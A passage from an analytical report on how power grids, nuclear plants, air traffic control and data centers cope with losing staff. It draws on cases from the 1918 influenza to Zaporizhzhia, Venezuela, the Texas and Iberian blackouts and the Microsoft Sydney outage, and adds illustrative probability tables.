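The Cumberland-Piedmont report is the only one that covers both staff and output. The larger mines had about half their usual workers, and many of the smaller ones had stopped completely. Output across the district therefore fell roughly in step with staffing, even though some mines had closed. A large mine with half its miners could presumably still work part of its coal, while a small mine was more likely to lose someone it could not operate without.

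The managers may have estimated output partly from attendance, in which case the two figures would match regardless of how much the mines produced. Clinch Valley News' *The Influenza Spreads Fast* (1918) gives a similar range of losses, 15 to 50 percent, but it relies on the same Fuel Administration report, so it is not independent confirmation.

Influenza also slowed coal deliveries. Managers in Ohio and West Virginia reported that illness among railway workers was holding up coal cars. Wormuth and colleagues cite a report that shipments to New York City of anthracite, a hard coal mined in eastern Pennsylvania, fell about 17 percent below normal.

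Miners could make up some of the lost output once the worst had passed. In central Pennsylvania, 70,000 miners voted to work on Sundays to do this, according to Utah Digital Newspapers' *Miners to Work on Sundays*. If they normally worked six days a week, one Sunday would add about a sixth of a week's output, enough to offset about three weeks of losses at 5 percent.

Despite the epidemic, US production of bituminous coal, the most common type, rose from 551.8 million short tons in 1917 to 579.4 million in 1918, according to Federal Reserve Economic Data's *Bituminous Coal Production for United States*. Losing a fifth of national output for four weeks would have reduced the 1918 total by only about 9 million tons, or 1.5 percent, so the annual rise is compatible with severe shortages in October.

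Sickness among staff also disrupted government offices in coastal Kenya, then under British rule. It led to slowdowns, closures and suspended services in four of the five district offices, according to *Impact of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic in Coastal Kenya*. The acting commissioner in Malindi wrote in November that influenza had delayed the district's work for ten days. Another letter said a journey had been postponed because no porters were available. Neither letter gives the share of staff who were absent, so it is unclear from the Kenyan record whether services fell in proportion to staffing.

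Some employers lost workers who had survived. In Jacksonville, drugstore soda fountains had trouble reopening at the end of October because their young employees had found other jobs while the fountains were closed.

### Ebola in West Africa

The Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 killed a far larger share of the people it infected than influenza does, but it infected few people. Wormuth and colleagues put the deaths at 11,310, about one in 2,000 people in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, where nearly all the cases occurred. Outside health care, most workplaces could have lost a large share of their staff only through fear or quarantine.

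The epidemic is also a poor test of how a grid copes with losing staff, because where blackouts are already common, it is hard to tell whether missing staff caused any particular one. Wormuth and colleagues cite World Bank figures for sub-Saharan Africa, where only 43 percent of people had electricity and 28 percent of health facilities had a reliable supply. They describe the reverse effect, in which unreliable electricity makes it harder to treat patients because hospitals need power for refrigeration, laboratories and ventilators.

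### Absence during COVID-19

COVID-19 reached countries with large, reliable grids, including the United States, where a monthly government survey of about 54,000 households records absence from work. *Increases in Health-Related Workplace Absenteeism Among Workers in Essential Critical Infrastructure Occupations* (Groenewold, Burrer and colleagues, 2020), a report from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), used that survey. It counted full-time workers as absent if illness, injury or another medical problem had kept them below 35 hours in the survey week. Absence for quarantine also counted in March and April 2020, but staying home out of fear or to look after children did not.

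By this measure, 2.4 percent of full-time workers were absent in March and 2.2 percent in April, close to the average for the previous five years. The increases were in jobs that people could not do from home.

| Occupational group | Absent in April 2020 | Expected from previous years |
|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 5.1% | 2.1% |
| Healthcare support | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| Production | 3.7% | 2.3% |
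| Transportation and moving goods | 3.6% | 2.5% |

The evidence for transportation workers is weaker than for the other three groups. The production group includes power plant operators, grid dispatchers and chip-fab technicians, but it also includes many more factory workers, such as meat and poultry processors. Power-line workers belong to the installation, maintenance and repair group, which had an absence rate of 3.5 percent in March and 2.0 percent in April.

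Groenewold and colleagues suggest several reasons why overall absence stayed low. Many people worked from home, employers took precautions, and few people over 70, the age group most likely to develop symptoms, had jobs. The researchers also warn that the survey covers one week a month and could miss local outbreaks. A low national average therefore does not prove that every site had enough staff. For example, if 3 percent of production sites had lost half their workers while the rest had normal absence, the group's average would have risen by about 1.4 points, which equals the entire observed increase.

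### How the power stayed on in 2020

Vasquez (2020) reported in *‘Abnormal system.’ Grid operators brace for the worst* that NERC, the grid's reliability regulator, found no specific threat to reliable grid operation from COVID-19 in the spring of 2020. But NERC warned that losing too many operators and maintenance workers could make it unsafe to keep supplying all customers. Power companies were considering how they would manage for up to nine months without two in five workers or any outside help.

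Low absence is probably the main reason this did not happen. If grid workers were absent about as often as the wider occupational groups they belong to, companies were missing a few percent of their staff, far fewer than planners had feared. Many companies also tried to keep infections out of their control rooms. In March 2020 National Grid, a utility in the northeastern United States, began housing 200 workers at a secret location, most of them in recreational vehicles. Another 200 replaced them at the end of the month, after a thorough cleaning. The operator of New York's high-voltage grid also housed employees on site.

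It is hard to tell how much this housing helped, because absence was also low in many jobs whose workers went home every night. Housing workers on site also requires a healthy group to replace them, so a company that had lost half its operators might be unable to relieve the people already there. Laura Schepis of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, said companies had to test workers before they moved in and throughout their stay to keep the virus out, but many utilities were struggling to get tests.

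A small outbreak could still close a site. Vasquez describes a power plant where a control-room operator tested positive and two crew members without symptoms isolated for 14 days. The plant shut down so that cleaners could disinfect the control unit, and it soon restarted. The loss of three workers might not have closed it alone. The rest of the grid could absorb the loss of one plant.

As a last resort, industry guidance also allowed a company that could not meet its minimum staffing to keep infected operators working together in a separate room. NERC and the federal energy regulator suggested bringing back capable retired operators, even if their certificates had expired. Jim Slevin, president of the Utility Workers Union of America, objected that equipment and procedures might have changed since they left and that people could get hurt. Retirees were also at higher risk from the virus.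 As of late April, Vasquez had found no reports that any company had brought them back.

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, demand for electricity fell in most countries. In April 2020 it was 25 percent lower than a year earlier in Spain, 17.7 percent lower in Italy and 14.2 percent lower in the United Kingdom, according to Wormuth and colleagues. In Sweden, which had few restrictions, it was 2.1 percent higher. On 2 April, customers of the US grid operator PJM used about 82,900 megawatts, while a forecast based on the day's actual weather would have predicted 90,900. PJM therefore had more spare power plants than usual at a time when the plants might have lost some of their staff. In 1918, by contrast, illness increased the number of telephone calls while reducing the number of operators.

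Control room work did not fall as much as demand did. Someone still had to be at each desk, and forecasts based on past demand had become less accurate. Operators sometimes had to cut wind and solar output to keep voltage from rising too high on lightly loaded local networks.

### Repairs that could wait

Companies also kept the power on by postponing maintenance. CIGRE, an international association of power-grid engineers, reports in *Rethinking power grid resilience* that staff shortages delayed both planned maintenance and emergency repairs. Some operators returned equipment to service early or postponed taking it out for maintenance, which kept more lines and plants available at the time but could reduce reliability later. In some countries, low demand let companies do more generator maintenance than usual.

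National Grid continued normal maintenance with masks and distancing, and its line crews worked outdoors, where the risk of infection was low. Wormuth and colleagues found that limits on field crews made regular maintenance schedules difficult to follow at other companies. They also expected the extra load on residential lines and transformers to age that equipment faster while inspections were harder to keep up.

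Postponing maintenance is much safer when the missing workers return, as most did in 2020, because they can help clear the backlog. The backlog would keep growing if they died.

CIGRE reported no major problems for the power industry at the time of writing, but shared DHS's concern about a severe storm during a pandemic. Wormuth and colleagues published in November 2020, too early to see the effects of several years of reduced maintenance. Their findings and CIGRE's are therefore evidence that grids can run through a short period of mild staff loss, but provide little evidence of how much deferred work grids can tolerate.

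### Deaths on a larger scale

No industrial grid has been through an epidemic that killed a large share of its staff. Even the worst local death rates from 1918 are small by comparison. Wynning History's *Heroic Work* (2020), a local history article, reports that more than 500 of about 8,000 residents (about 6 percent) died in less than a month in Minersville, a Pennsylvania coal town. Mines there may have lost a larger share of their workers, because the 1918 influenza killed many young adults.

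Even in Minersville, too few people died to reveal a failure threshold at a 40 percent loss of staff. If each operator had a 6 percent chance of dying, the illustrative control room that needs 12 of its 20 operators would almost certainly stay open. The fab with 200 skills and three holders of each would have about a 4 percent chance of losing any skill. Gradual degradation would also cause only modest damage at this death rate. Deaths on the scale of 1918 are therefore too few to show whether a grid or a fab would fail gradually or suddenly.

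The 1918 epidemic is more informative because absence was high enough that minimum crew sizes could matter. The larger mines and the telephone exchanges kept working with about half their staff, while many small mines closed. A manual telephone exchange with fewer operators can still connect some calls, and a utility's repair crews can likewise do part of their work when short of staff, but a control room has to balance the whole grid even when half its operators are absent.

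These shortages also ended quickly. Influenza cases in Jacksonville and Philadelphia were falling by late October, weeks after absence had become severe. A service can get through a few weeks of absence by using stocks and postponing work, so the absence can end before any delayed failure appears. The Omicron wave of COVID-19 in the winter of 2021 to 2022 was a harder test because it infected far more people at once than the wave of spring 2020. But it also passed within months and left nearly all workers alive, so it is not evidence of what happens when stocks run out and the workers who would replenish them are dead.

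## Staff losses and grid collapses without an epidemic

Skilled workers also leave essential services because of war, low wages or missed paychecks. Some of these losses have been deeper than the absences of 1918 and have lasted for years. A Ukrainian nuclear plant lost more than half its staff, and Venezuela's power company lost almost half its skilled employees. Whatever drove the workers away usually damaged the service in other ways too, so the effect of losing staff is hard to isolate.

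### The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant

Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine, is Europe's largest nuclear plant. Its six reactors supplied over a fifth of Ukraine's electricity before Russian forces occupied the plant in March 2022. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, now runs it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, has had experts there since September 2022.

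Staffing at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant fell 61 percent, from about 11,500 before the war to 4,500 in February 2024, according to the IAEA's *Update 209* (2024). That same month, the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, put the number at 2,000 to 3,000 in an interview quoted in Firstpost's *Security still fragile at Ukraine's Russian-occupied nuclear power plant*. The two counts may cover different groups of workers. Later in 2024 the plant told the IAEA that it had about 5,000 staff and 800 open positions. Rosatom says its plants normally employ far fewer people than Ukrainian ones, so the pre-war figure may overstate what the site needs.

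The loss of reactor operators looks even larger. Energoatom, the Ukrainian state company that owns the plant, says 22 of the 159 licensed operators there remain, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant left with just 22 reactor operators* (2026). Of the rest, 122 left and 15 refused to sign contracts with Rosatom. Energoatom says training an operator takes around ten years.

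The six control rooms are still staffed. IAEA experts saw at least three authorized people in each in the summer of 2025, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025). Three is the Russian minimum for a reactor in cold shutdown, when it is off and its cooling water is below boiling point. The minimum is four for a reactor in hot shutdown, when it is off but still hot enough to make steam.

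Six control rooms with three people each have 18 seats to fill around the clock. Working an average of 54 hours a week, 22 operators could fill only seven of them. Energoatom's count must therefore leave out most of the people in those seats, presumably including staff whom Russia sent from elsewhere. In a pandemic, other plants would have few people to send.

Energoatom has reason to stress the shortage, while Rosatom has reason to deny it. The IAEA is more neutral. In 2024 its experts could count the operators, but they could not talk freely with control-room staff, so they could not independently judge the operators' knowledge and experience.

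Maintenance suffered more than operation. In May 2023 the plant had enough operators for its reduced activity but too few maintenance workers, and it had not followed its maintenance program for many months, according to the IAEA's *Update 157*. Contractors who used to do some of the work were gone, and spare parts were scarce. Grossi said that maintaining the plant for long with only essential staff was unsustainable. More than two years later, IAEA experts still found maintenance less comprehensive than they would expect in normal conditions.

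The plant also lost many of the instructors who could train replacements. In February 2024 its training center had 119 of its original 260, according to the IAEA's *Update 211* (2024). Managers were cross-training each operator to work on all six reactors. Previously, separate licenses had covered units 1 to 4 and units 5 and 6.

So far the plant has avoided a nuclear accident. In April 2026 Grossi called it "adequately staffed, considering it is in cold shutdown" (Kyiv Independent, *Loss of specialists at occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant 'not a major issue'*, 2026). By August 2026 it had lost all outside power 25 times since the war began without losing reactor cooling (Rostampour, *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant*, 2026). The emergency diesel generators start automatically, but someone has to maintain and refuel them. In 2025 the site had enough diesel for about 20 days.

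Those 25 outages mostly reflect the war, which has damaged power lines and hindered their repair. The war also makes it hard to attribute the poor maintenance to missing staff, because the plant would have struggled to get parts even with a full workforce.

The main limitation of the evidence from Zaporizhzhia is that none of its six reactors has produced power since September 2022. A reactor that is off needs a smaller crew, and its fuel gives off less heat every year, so operators have more time to correct mistakes. The plant is therefore evidence of how many people it takes to keep idle reactors safe, but it provides little evidence of how many it takes to keep reactors generating. The U.S. Department of Energy (2024) warned that losing even a few experienced, licensed operators could have a large effect on safety.

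Restarting the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant would be a better test of the effect of staffing. Russia's nuclear regulator has issued operating licenses for units 1 and 2, and Russia aims to restart reactors when conditions allow, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian regulator issues operating licence for second Zaporizhzhia unit*. But the reservoir that supplied the plant's cooling water is gone, so a failed restart might not reveal much about staffing.

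### Venezuela's power company

Venezuela's grid, unlike Zaporizhzhia, had to keep supplying power as its skilled workers left. *Blackouts in Venezuela* (Viscidi and Graham, 2021) reports that almost half the skilled employees of Corpoelec, the state power company, left the country. Their wages barely covered the daily bus ride to work. MercoPress (2019) reports that some 25,000 people had left the electricity sector as a whole.

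A blackout spread across Venezuela on 7 March 2019. Four days later, power had returned only intermittently and in a few places, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Why Venezuela Remains with No Power* (2019). At the end of the month, the government announced 30 days of electricity rationing.

Viscidi and Graham conclude that wildfires overheated one of the main lines carrying power west from the Guri Dam, and that the other lines then overloaded and failed. Two engineers said that crews had stopped routinely clearing brush beneath the lines three years earlier. If so, the lines kept working for three years while the brush grew, and then most of the country lost power at once.

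The grid had also become less able to withstand the loss of those lines. Its planners expected Guri to supply about 60 percent of the country's electricity, but by 2019 it supplied about 80 percent, according to the Associated Press (2019). Fuel-burning plants could not make up the difference, which IHS Markit, a research firm, attributes to shortages of equipment and fuel.

Explanations for the blackout differ. The government blamed sabotage. Viscidi and Graham attribute the neglected lines to almost two decades of mismanagement, which had drained the power sector of money and people. Dialogue Earth's *Venezuela's electricity emergency swallows up tens of millions of dollars* describes allegations of corruption in electricity contracts.

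Sanctions may also have slowed the recovery, as the trade site Electricity Forum suggests, but they are a weaker explanation for the initial failure. The United States imposed sanctions on Venezuela's state oil company in January 2019, when the brush had already been growing for almost three years. Earlier financial sanctions may have made parts harder to buy, but cutting brush requires few imports.

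Corpoelec's lack of money also caused both the departures and the decay, since it could not pay its engineers or buy parts. We therefore can't infer from Venezuela what losing half the skilled staff would do to a well-funded grid. A well-funded utility would enter a pandemic with sound equipment and full warehouses, so it might last longer than Corpoelec did with the same loss. But Corpoelec's workers left over several years, which gave managers time to reassign those who stayed.

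### Air traffic control in two government shutdowns

Absences over unpaid wages immediately disrupted US air traffic control in January 2019. During a government shutdown, controllers must work without pay until Congress agrees on funding. On 25 January, the 35th day of a shutdown, six controllers at a center in Virginia and four at one in Florida called in sick, according to CNN (2019). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the system, halted flights bound for New York's LaGuardia airport for just over an hour. Delays spread to airports including Newark, Philadelphia and Atlanta.

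Ten people were a tiny share of the country's controllers but a large share of a local team. Good Morning America (2019) reported that six of the 13 controllers scheduled at the Virginia center were absent. That figure may cover only one shift or one part of the center, since 13 is few for a center that manages some of the country's busiest airspace.

Controllers divide the sky into sectors and watch the aircraft in each one. When the two centers ran short of staff, they combined sectors, which reduced the number of flights they could handle, according to NYCAviation's *What Did and Didn't Happen at LaGuardia Today?* (2019). The FAA kept some flights on the ground when more were due to cross that airspace than the centers could accept.

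Suppose 150 aircraft are due to fly and 13 controllers can each handle 15, or 195 in total. Three controllers can be absent without delaying any flights, but each further absence holds back 15, so six absences hold back 45, or 30 percent.

The FAA could not easily replace the missing controllers. Controllers were trained for specific jobs, their number nationwide was at a 30-year low, and they could not work more than 10 hours a day or six days a week. Delays continued for the rest of the day after the FAA had fixed the staffing problem.

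The FAA protected safety by accepting fewer flights. A pilots' union representative told Michigan Public (2025) that controllers "meter the amount of aircraft that the system can hold." In 2019 the FAA brought in extra staff, rerouted traffic and spaced aircraft farther apart, according to DW's *US airports hit by delays amid government shutdown*.

During a longer shutdown in the fall of 2025, the FAA reduced traffic in advance. Its *Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations on the Use of Navigable Airspace* (2025) required airlines to cut domestic flights at 40 busy airports by 4 percent on 7 November, rising to 10 percent a week later. Facilities short of staff could also stop serving parachute flights and practice approaches, and companies could launch rockets only at night. The FAA cited delays, fatigue and concerns in voluntary safety reports.

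The cuts never reached 10 percent. On 8 November, facilities reported a record 81 staffing triggers, the FAA's term for staff shortages that may require it to restrict traffic. They reported one on 16 November, four days after the shutdown ended, and the FAA (2025) lifted the order the next morning.

The controllers were alive and qualified, and they came back once their pay was secure, so neither shutdown shows how air traffic control would cope with deaths. The FAA also chose how many flights to accept, so the number of flights cut reflects its caution as well as the staff shortage.

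Grid operators can do something similar by shedding load, but they may have only minutes to do it, because the frequency starts to fall as soon as demand exceeds supply. An aircraft can wait at the gate for hours without endangering others.

### How quickly a staffed grid can fail

In February 2021 Texas came close to a total blackout with no reported shortage of grid staff. Extreme cold stopped many power plants and cut off fuel to others. More than 1,000 generating units in Texas and neighboring states had trouble, and 57 percent of them burned gas, according to Utility Dive (2021). For more than two days, an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was out of service on the Texas grid, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the official inquiry by the federal regulator FERC and the grid reliability body NERC. That was nearly half the grid's record winter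 demand of 69,871 megawatts.

ERCOT, the operator of the Texas grid, ordered utilities to cut off up to 20,000 megawatts of demand. This was the largest manually controlled load shedding in US history, according to FERC's *Final Report on February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* (2021). ERCOT later said the grid had been 4 minutes and 37 seconds from a blackout that could have lasted months, NBC DFW reported. It was facing heavy criticism for the outages and had reason to stress how much worse they could have been, but its claim fits the way generators disconnect themselves when frequency stays too low.

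More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures* (2021). ERCOT's timeline, reproduced on the blog Desdemona Despair, shows that the grid operator canceled its last outage orders at 12:42 a.m. on 18 February and returned to normal operations the next morning. Some customers still had no power after the orders ended because ice had damaged lines and crews had to restore service by hand.

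The Texas operators shed load in time to keep the rest of the grid running, which they might not have managed if some of them had been absent or exhausted. But having staff at work had not prevented the emergency. Cold weather had also put the power supply at risk in 2011, 2014 and 2018, and many plants had not met winter recommendations. Protecting pipes and instruments from frost is routine work, and a company short of staff would be tempted to postpone it because the neglect goes unnoticed until a freeze.

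The operators in Spain and Portugal did not have the same success in the blackout of April 2025. The first power plants disconnected at 12:32 p.m. Within about 90 seconds both grids had lost all their demand, 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication.

Texas ran short of power, which lowered the frequency. The Iberian collapse involved rising voltage, which can also damage equipment, so generators disconnect when it gets too high. Some of the generators that disconnected had been holding the voltage down, so it rose further and others disconnected too. According to ENTSO-E, this was the first blackout in continental Europe in which generators disconnected one after another as voltage rose.

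The final report was written by a panel of 49 people from grid operators and regulators, chaired by experts from two unaffected operators. It lists oscillations and rapid drops in generators' output among the causes, along with the gaps in voltage control (ENTSO-E, 2026). Earlier in the day, operators could have changed the conditions that made the grid vulnerable, but once the cascade had started, even a full crew had little chance of stopping it.

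Low demand tends to raise the voltage on power lines, as it did during COVID-19. A lethal pandemic could reduce demand much further and for longer. That would leave more spare generation, which protects the grid from a shortage like the one in Texas, but would make high voltage harder to control with fewer operators.

Both events show that a grid can go from near-normal service to a total blackout, or the brink of one, in minutes, but neither is evidence that losing staff causes blackouts.

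### From missing workers to a blackout

These cases suggest how a gradual loss of staff could end in a sudden blackout. First, small faults become more common and last longer, because brush grows under power lines, as it did in Venezuela, and repairs are delayed.

In the second step, faults begin to overlap. The grid can withstand the loss of any one line or plant, but it is in danger when a second fails before crews have repaired the first. Suppose two lines carry power to a region, and each is out of service 1 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are out together, cutting off the region, for 0.01 percent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If a shortage of repair crews raises each line's share to 5 percent, the region is cut off for 0.25 percent of the time, or about 22 hours a year, which is 25 times as long.

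Real lines can do worse than this because their faults can cluster, as infections do in a control-room shift. In Venezuela, the lines from Guri ran through the same landscape, and losing one overloaded the rest.

Third, fewer operators are left to stop a fault from spreading. Texas avoided a total blackout because operators shed load within minutes. Tired or inexperienced operators might act too late, and if the desk were unstaffed no one could act at all, although automatic load shedding would still give some protection.

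The risk of collapse can therefore rise steadily while the power stays on. Suppose a grid normally collapses once in 50 years on average, and staff losses raise that to once in 20 months. The grid would still have about a 55 percent chance of getting through the next year without a collapse, and its customers might notice only more local outages. Among 100 such grids, about 45 would collapse over the year. The number of collapsed grids would rise gradually, but each region would lose its power all at once.

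The harm then depends on how quickly a crew can restart the grid:

| Time to restart after a collapse | Result if collapses come every 20 months on average |
|---|---|
| One day | About 14 hours a year without power |
| Ten days | About 6 days a year without power |
| Nobody can restart it | 45% chance of a permanent blackout within one year, 70% within two |

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured how a loss of staff changes the rate of collapse. The comparison shows that the ability to restart a grid matters more than the number of collapses. A grid that fails every 20 months is a serious nuisance if a crew can restart it in a day, but if nobody can restart it, the first failure is permanent.

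None of the cases shows the whole sequence under controlled conditions. Venezuela comes closest, with missing staff, neglected lines, a sudden blackout and a slow recovery, but it also lacked money, fuel and parts. Texas and the Iberian Peninsula show only how fast a grid can fail, and the shutdowns show only how operators can cut service to maintain safety.

### The people a restart takes

Digital Substation reports that Portugal needed about 12 hours to restart its grid in April 2025 and Spain about 16. The Spanish figure matches the time when all substations were live, which was before every customer had power. Twelve hours is a long shift, so the people who began the restart may not have been the ones who finished it.

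The number of people who worked on the restart is much harder to establish than the time it took, but a restart needs more people than steady running because more work has to be done at once. One national control room normally balances one grid, but during the restart Spain had eight electrical islands to balance separately. Plant crews, who normally stagger the work of bringing generators back, had to bring back many at the same time. Substations may also need crews on site if remote controls fail.

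The control room with 20 operators illustrates the gap. It needs 12 of them to cover its shifts, which puts about three people at work at any moment. Suppose that a black start needs eight at once, two for each of four islands, for 16 hours. Two eight-hour shifts would then require 16 operators. A room with 12 to 15 survivors could run the grid but could not restart it:

| Chance that each operator is gone | Can run and restart the grid | Can run it but not restart it | Can do neither |
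|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 63% | 36% | 1% |
| 30% | 24% | 65% | 11% |
| 40% | 5% | 54% | 40% |

If 30 percent of staff were lost, a control room would most likely work normally but be unable to restore power after a blackout. Its daily output would not reveal that it had lost this ability.

Emergency overtime could make up for some of the missing operators. A control room with only eight survivors could attempt the restart if all eight stayed for the full 16 hours. But some early attempts failed even in Spain, and each failure adds hours. In Venezuela, where power was still mostly out on the fifth day, one long shift would not have been enough. Overtime in the control room also can't replace missing crews at the plants and substations.

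The French grid helped Spain restart its grid. In a pandemic, a neighboring grid might also have collapsed or have too few operators to help.

A crew without the right skills can also make a restart harder. IHS Markit reports that unskilled workers in Venezuela damaged generators, transformers and power lines in repeated attempts to restore power. Each failed attempt can add repairs, so the next one needs more skilled people. IHS Markit considered a nationwide blackout lasting months unlikely but realistic.

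## Operating records of data centers and chip fabs

When the grid fails, a data center can usually switch to its own generators, while a chip fab usually stops. Even when the power is on, a fab needs constant adjustment and repair, whereas servers can run for years without anyone touching them. The evidence on data centers comes mostly from industry surveys, company reports and one undersea experiment, and the evidence on fabs mostly from accidents during which nearly all the staff were available to help.

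### How few people run a data center

Industry representatives told JLARC, the audit commission of Virginia's legislature, that a typical data center of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, about half of them contractors. The usual night crew is three people, according to John Booth, a consultant quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Staffing levels*, though he and others stress that the right number depends on the site's design and automation.

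Keeping three people on site at all hours takes 504 hours of work a week. Thirteen people can cover that on 40-hour weeks, or nine on 60-hour weeks. By headcount, a site with 50 workers could therefore lose about four-fifths of them and still keep its usual night crew of three on site around the clock.

The margin is much smaller for individual trades. Suppose the site has six electrical technicians and wants one on duty at all times. Three can cover this by working 56 hours a week each, so the site can lose only half of them. If the contractors also serve other sites, several data centers may depend on the same few people in an emergency.

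Many operators already struggle to fill these jobs. The Uptime Institute, a data center advisory and certification company, found in its *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) that 53 percent of operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46 percent a year earlier. The most common skills gaps were in electrical work and junior operations, each reported by 38 percent. Junior staff also leave most often, according to the institute's *Staffing crisis persists as colos struggle to retain junior operators* (2025).

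Over the same years, outages became less common. In 2020, 74 percent of operators told the institute they had had a significant outage in the previous three years, compared with 47 percent in 2026. Donnellan and colleagues attribute the decline to investment in spare equipment, monitoring and procedures, and to a growing share of newer, larger sites in the sample. Mild staff shortages evidently did not stop reliability from improving, but the surveys include no sites that had lost half their technicians.

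### The Sydney outage of 2023

The best-documented case of a small crew running out of time is a Microsoft outage in Sydney on 30 August 2023. Lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles away, and the resulting voltage dip shut down the chillers, which cool the water for the data halls. Some restarted automatically, but the team on site had to restart the other 13 one at a time, going from roof to roof across several buildings.

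By the time the staff reached the last five chillers, the water in the pipes was so hot that a protective mechanism blocked the restart. Two data halls that needed at least four of their seven chillers kept getting hotter, and nearly three hours after the voltage dip the staff began shutting down the remaining servers there, much as grid operators shed load. With less heat coming in, the water cooled, and the chillers were running again 38 minutes later. Most services were back that day, but full recovery took until 3 September.

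Some of the heat damage had to be repaired by hand. According to the iTnews article *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*, technicians removed storage components and put them back one by one to find those that kept machines from starting.

In its preliminary review, Microsoft called the night staffing "insufficient" and temporarily raised the team from three to seven. It later said that the three were only those available to restart chillers, and that other staff had been on site. It concluded that three people would have been enough if they had first restarted the chillers serving the hottest halls. Microsoft has since changed the restart order and updated the software that should have restarted the chillers automatically.

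A rough calculation suggests that both explanations can be right. The team restarted eight chillers in the time available. At the same pace, two teams could have restarted 16, while a team half as fast would have restarted four. More people would have helped, and so would a better list of what to do first. Booth instead blamed the design, because he thought the backup generators should have kept the cooling running.

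Contractors might have arrived too late. Booth says they often promise to respond within four hours, but the Sydney servers had to shut down in under three. A data center can therefore run for years without its crew size making a difference, until an emergency in which crew size determines the outcome.

### When people cause the outage

People also cause many outages. Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026) reports that 92 percent of 220 respondents thought human error had contributed at least slightly to their organization's serious outages over the previous three years. When asked to choose up to three ways this had happened, 59 percent said staff had failed to follow procedures, and about a quarter chose insufficient staff. These are managers' opinions, and the institute sells training and assessments, so it has a reason to emphasize human error.

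Some of these errors can happen only while people work on equipment. In late 2025, a mistake during cooling maintenance at a CyrusOne data center stopped the trading systems of the exchange company CME for 11 hours. The same year, a battery caught fire while workers were removing it from a South Korean government site, and the government permanently lost hundreds of terabytes of data.

A site that has lost most of its staff would postpone maintenance and avoid some of the accidents that happen during it, so it might have fewer outages than usual in the first months. But its batteries would still age and its chillers would still need servicing, and equipment would later fail for lack of maintenance.

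### Running with nobody inside

Microsoft tested a data center with no one on site in Project Natick. In June 2018 it lowered a sealed steel cylinder containing 864 servers to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands, 117 feet down. The cylinder held dry nitrogen instead of air, and seawater carried away the heat. Microsoft monitored the servers remotely and raised the cylinder in July 2020.

Eight of the 864 servers in Microsoft's underwater data center had failed after two years, according to ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years*. TechRadar's *Microsoft's deep sea experiment just revealed some very shocking server data* also reports eight failures, but out of 855 servers. Microsoft puts the failure rate at one-eighth of that on land. When it published the result, its researchers suspected but had not confirmed that nitrogen helped because it is less corrosive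 than oxygen, and that the servers benefited from having nobody around to bump them.

The experiment is good evidence that ordinary servers can run for two years without repairs, but much weaker evidence about a whole data center. Seawater cooling removed the need for chillers like those that failed in Sydney, and the electricity came from the Orkney grid, whose staff were at work. The cylinder used 240 kilowatts, according to Microsoft's *Project Natick*, so a 100-megawatt site would use more than 400 times as much. Microsoft planned for up to five years without maintenance but ended the trial after about two.

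AI chips fail more often. Meta reported in 2024 that unexpected problems had interrupted the training of its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 Nvidia chips 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Faulty chips or their attached memory caused 220 of the interruptions. Software restarted the training in nearly every case, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

If all 220 faults had been permanent, chips would have failed at a rate of about 9 percent a year. The true rate of permanent failure was probably lower, since a restart clears some faults. But the chips were fairly new, and old hardware usually fails more often. Newer AI systems also use more power per rack and often rely on liquid cooling, so Meta's figures may not apply to them.

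The table shows how capacity would shrink if nobody repaired anything and failure rates stayed constant. The figures for land-based servers assume eight times Natick's failure rate. Meta's servers held eight chips each, so the last column assumes that one failed chip disables all eight.

| Time without repairs | Natick servers | Ordinary servers on land | AI chips, each usable alone | AI servers that stop when one chip fails |
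|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99.5% | 96% | 91% | 48% |
| 2 years | 99% | 93% | 83% | 23% |
| 5 years | 98% | 82% | 64% | 3% |
| 10 years | 95% | 68% | 40% | under 0.1% |

The last two columns have the same chip failure rate but differ in whether software can work around a dead chip or a technician can move working chips into other servers. If either is possible, half the chips would still be in use after about seven and a half years; otherwise, half the capacity would be gone in less than a year.

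These curves are all smooth, but they cover only the computers. The site would also need its pumps, switches and network links to keep working. According to the Uptime Institute, fiber cable problems were the leading cause of outages reported in the media in 2025, and repairs usually require somebody to go to the cable. Without those repairs, a data center could be cut off from its users even if it had full power and cooling.

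Few operators let software manage the site alone. In the 2026 survey, 71 percent said they would trust a properly trained AI system to analyze sensor data or rank alarms, but only 16 percent would let one reconfigure electrical and cooling equipment.

### Backup power and its fuel

Power problems are the most common cause of serious data center outages. In the 2026 survey, 56 percent of the 85 operators who answered named power as the main cause of their latest one. The institute does not count a grid failure as a cause, since a data center should keep running through one. The backup battery system failed most often, followed by the switches that move the site between power sources, and by the generators.

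Operators protect themselves with spare equipment. A site that needs four generators has five under an arrangement called N+1 and eight under one called 2N. According to Donnellan and colleagues, 44 percent of operators mostly use 2N for power equipment and 40 percent use N+1. Spares partly make up for missing maintenance. In the table, any four generators can carry the site, and whether one fails to start doesn't depend on the others.

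| Chance that each generator fails to start | N+1 site has enough | 2N site has enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 53% | 94% |
| 50% | 19% | 64% |

These probabilities are illustrative. Spare generators would help much less if all the generators shared stale fuel or a faulty control system, because they would fail together. In Sydney, a single voltage dip stopped all five running chillers that served the two data halls, and only one of the two spares worked.

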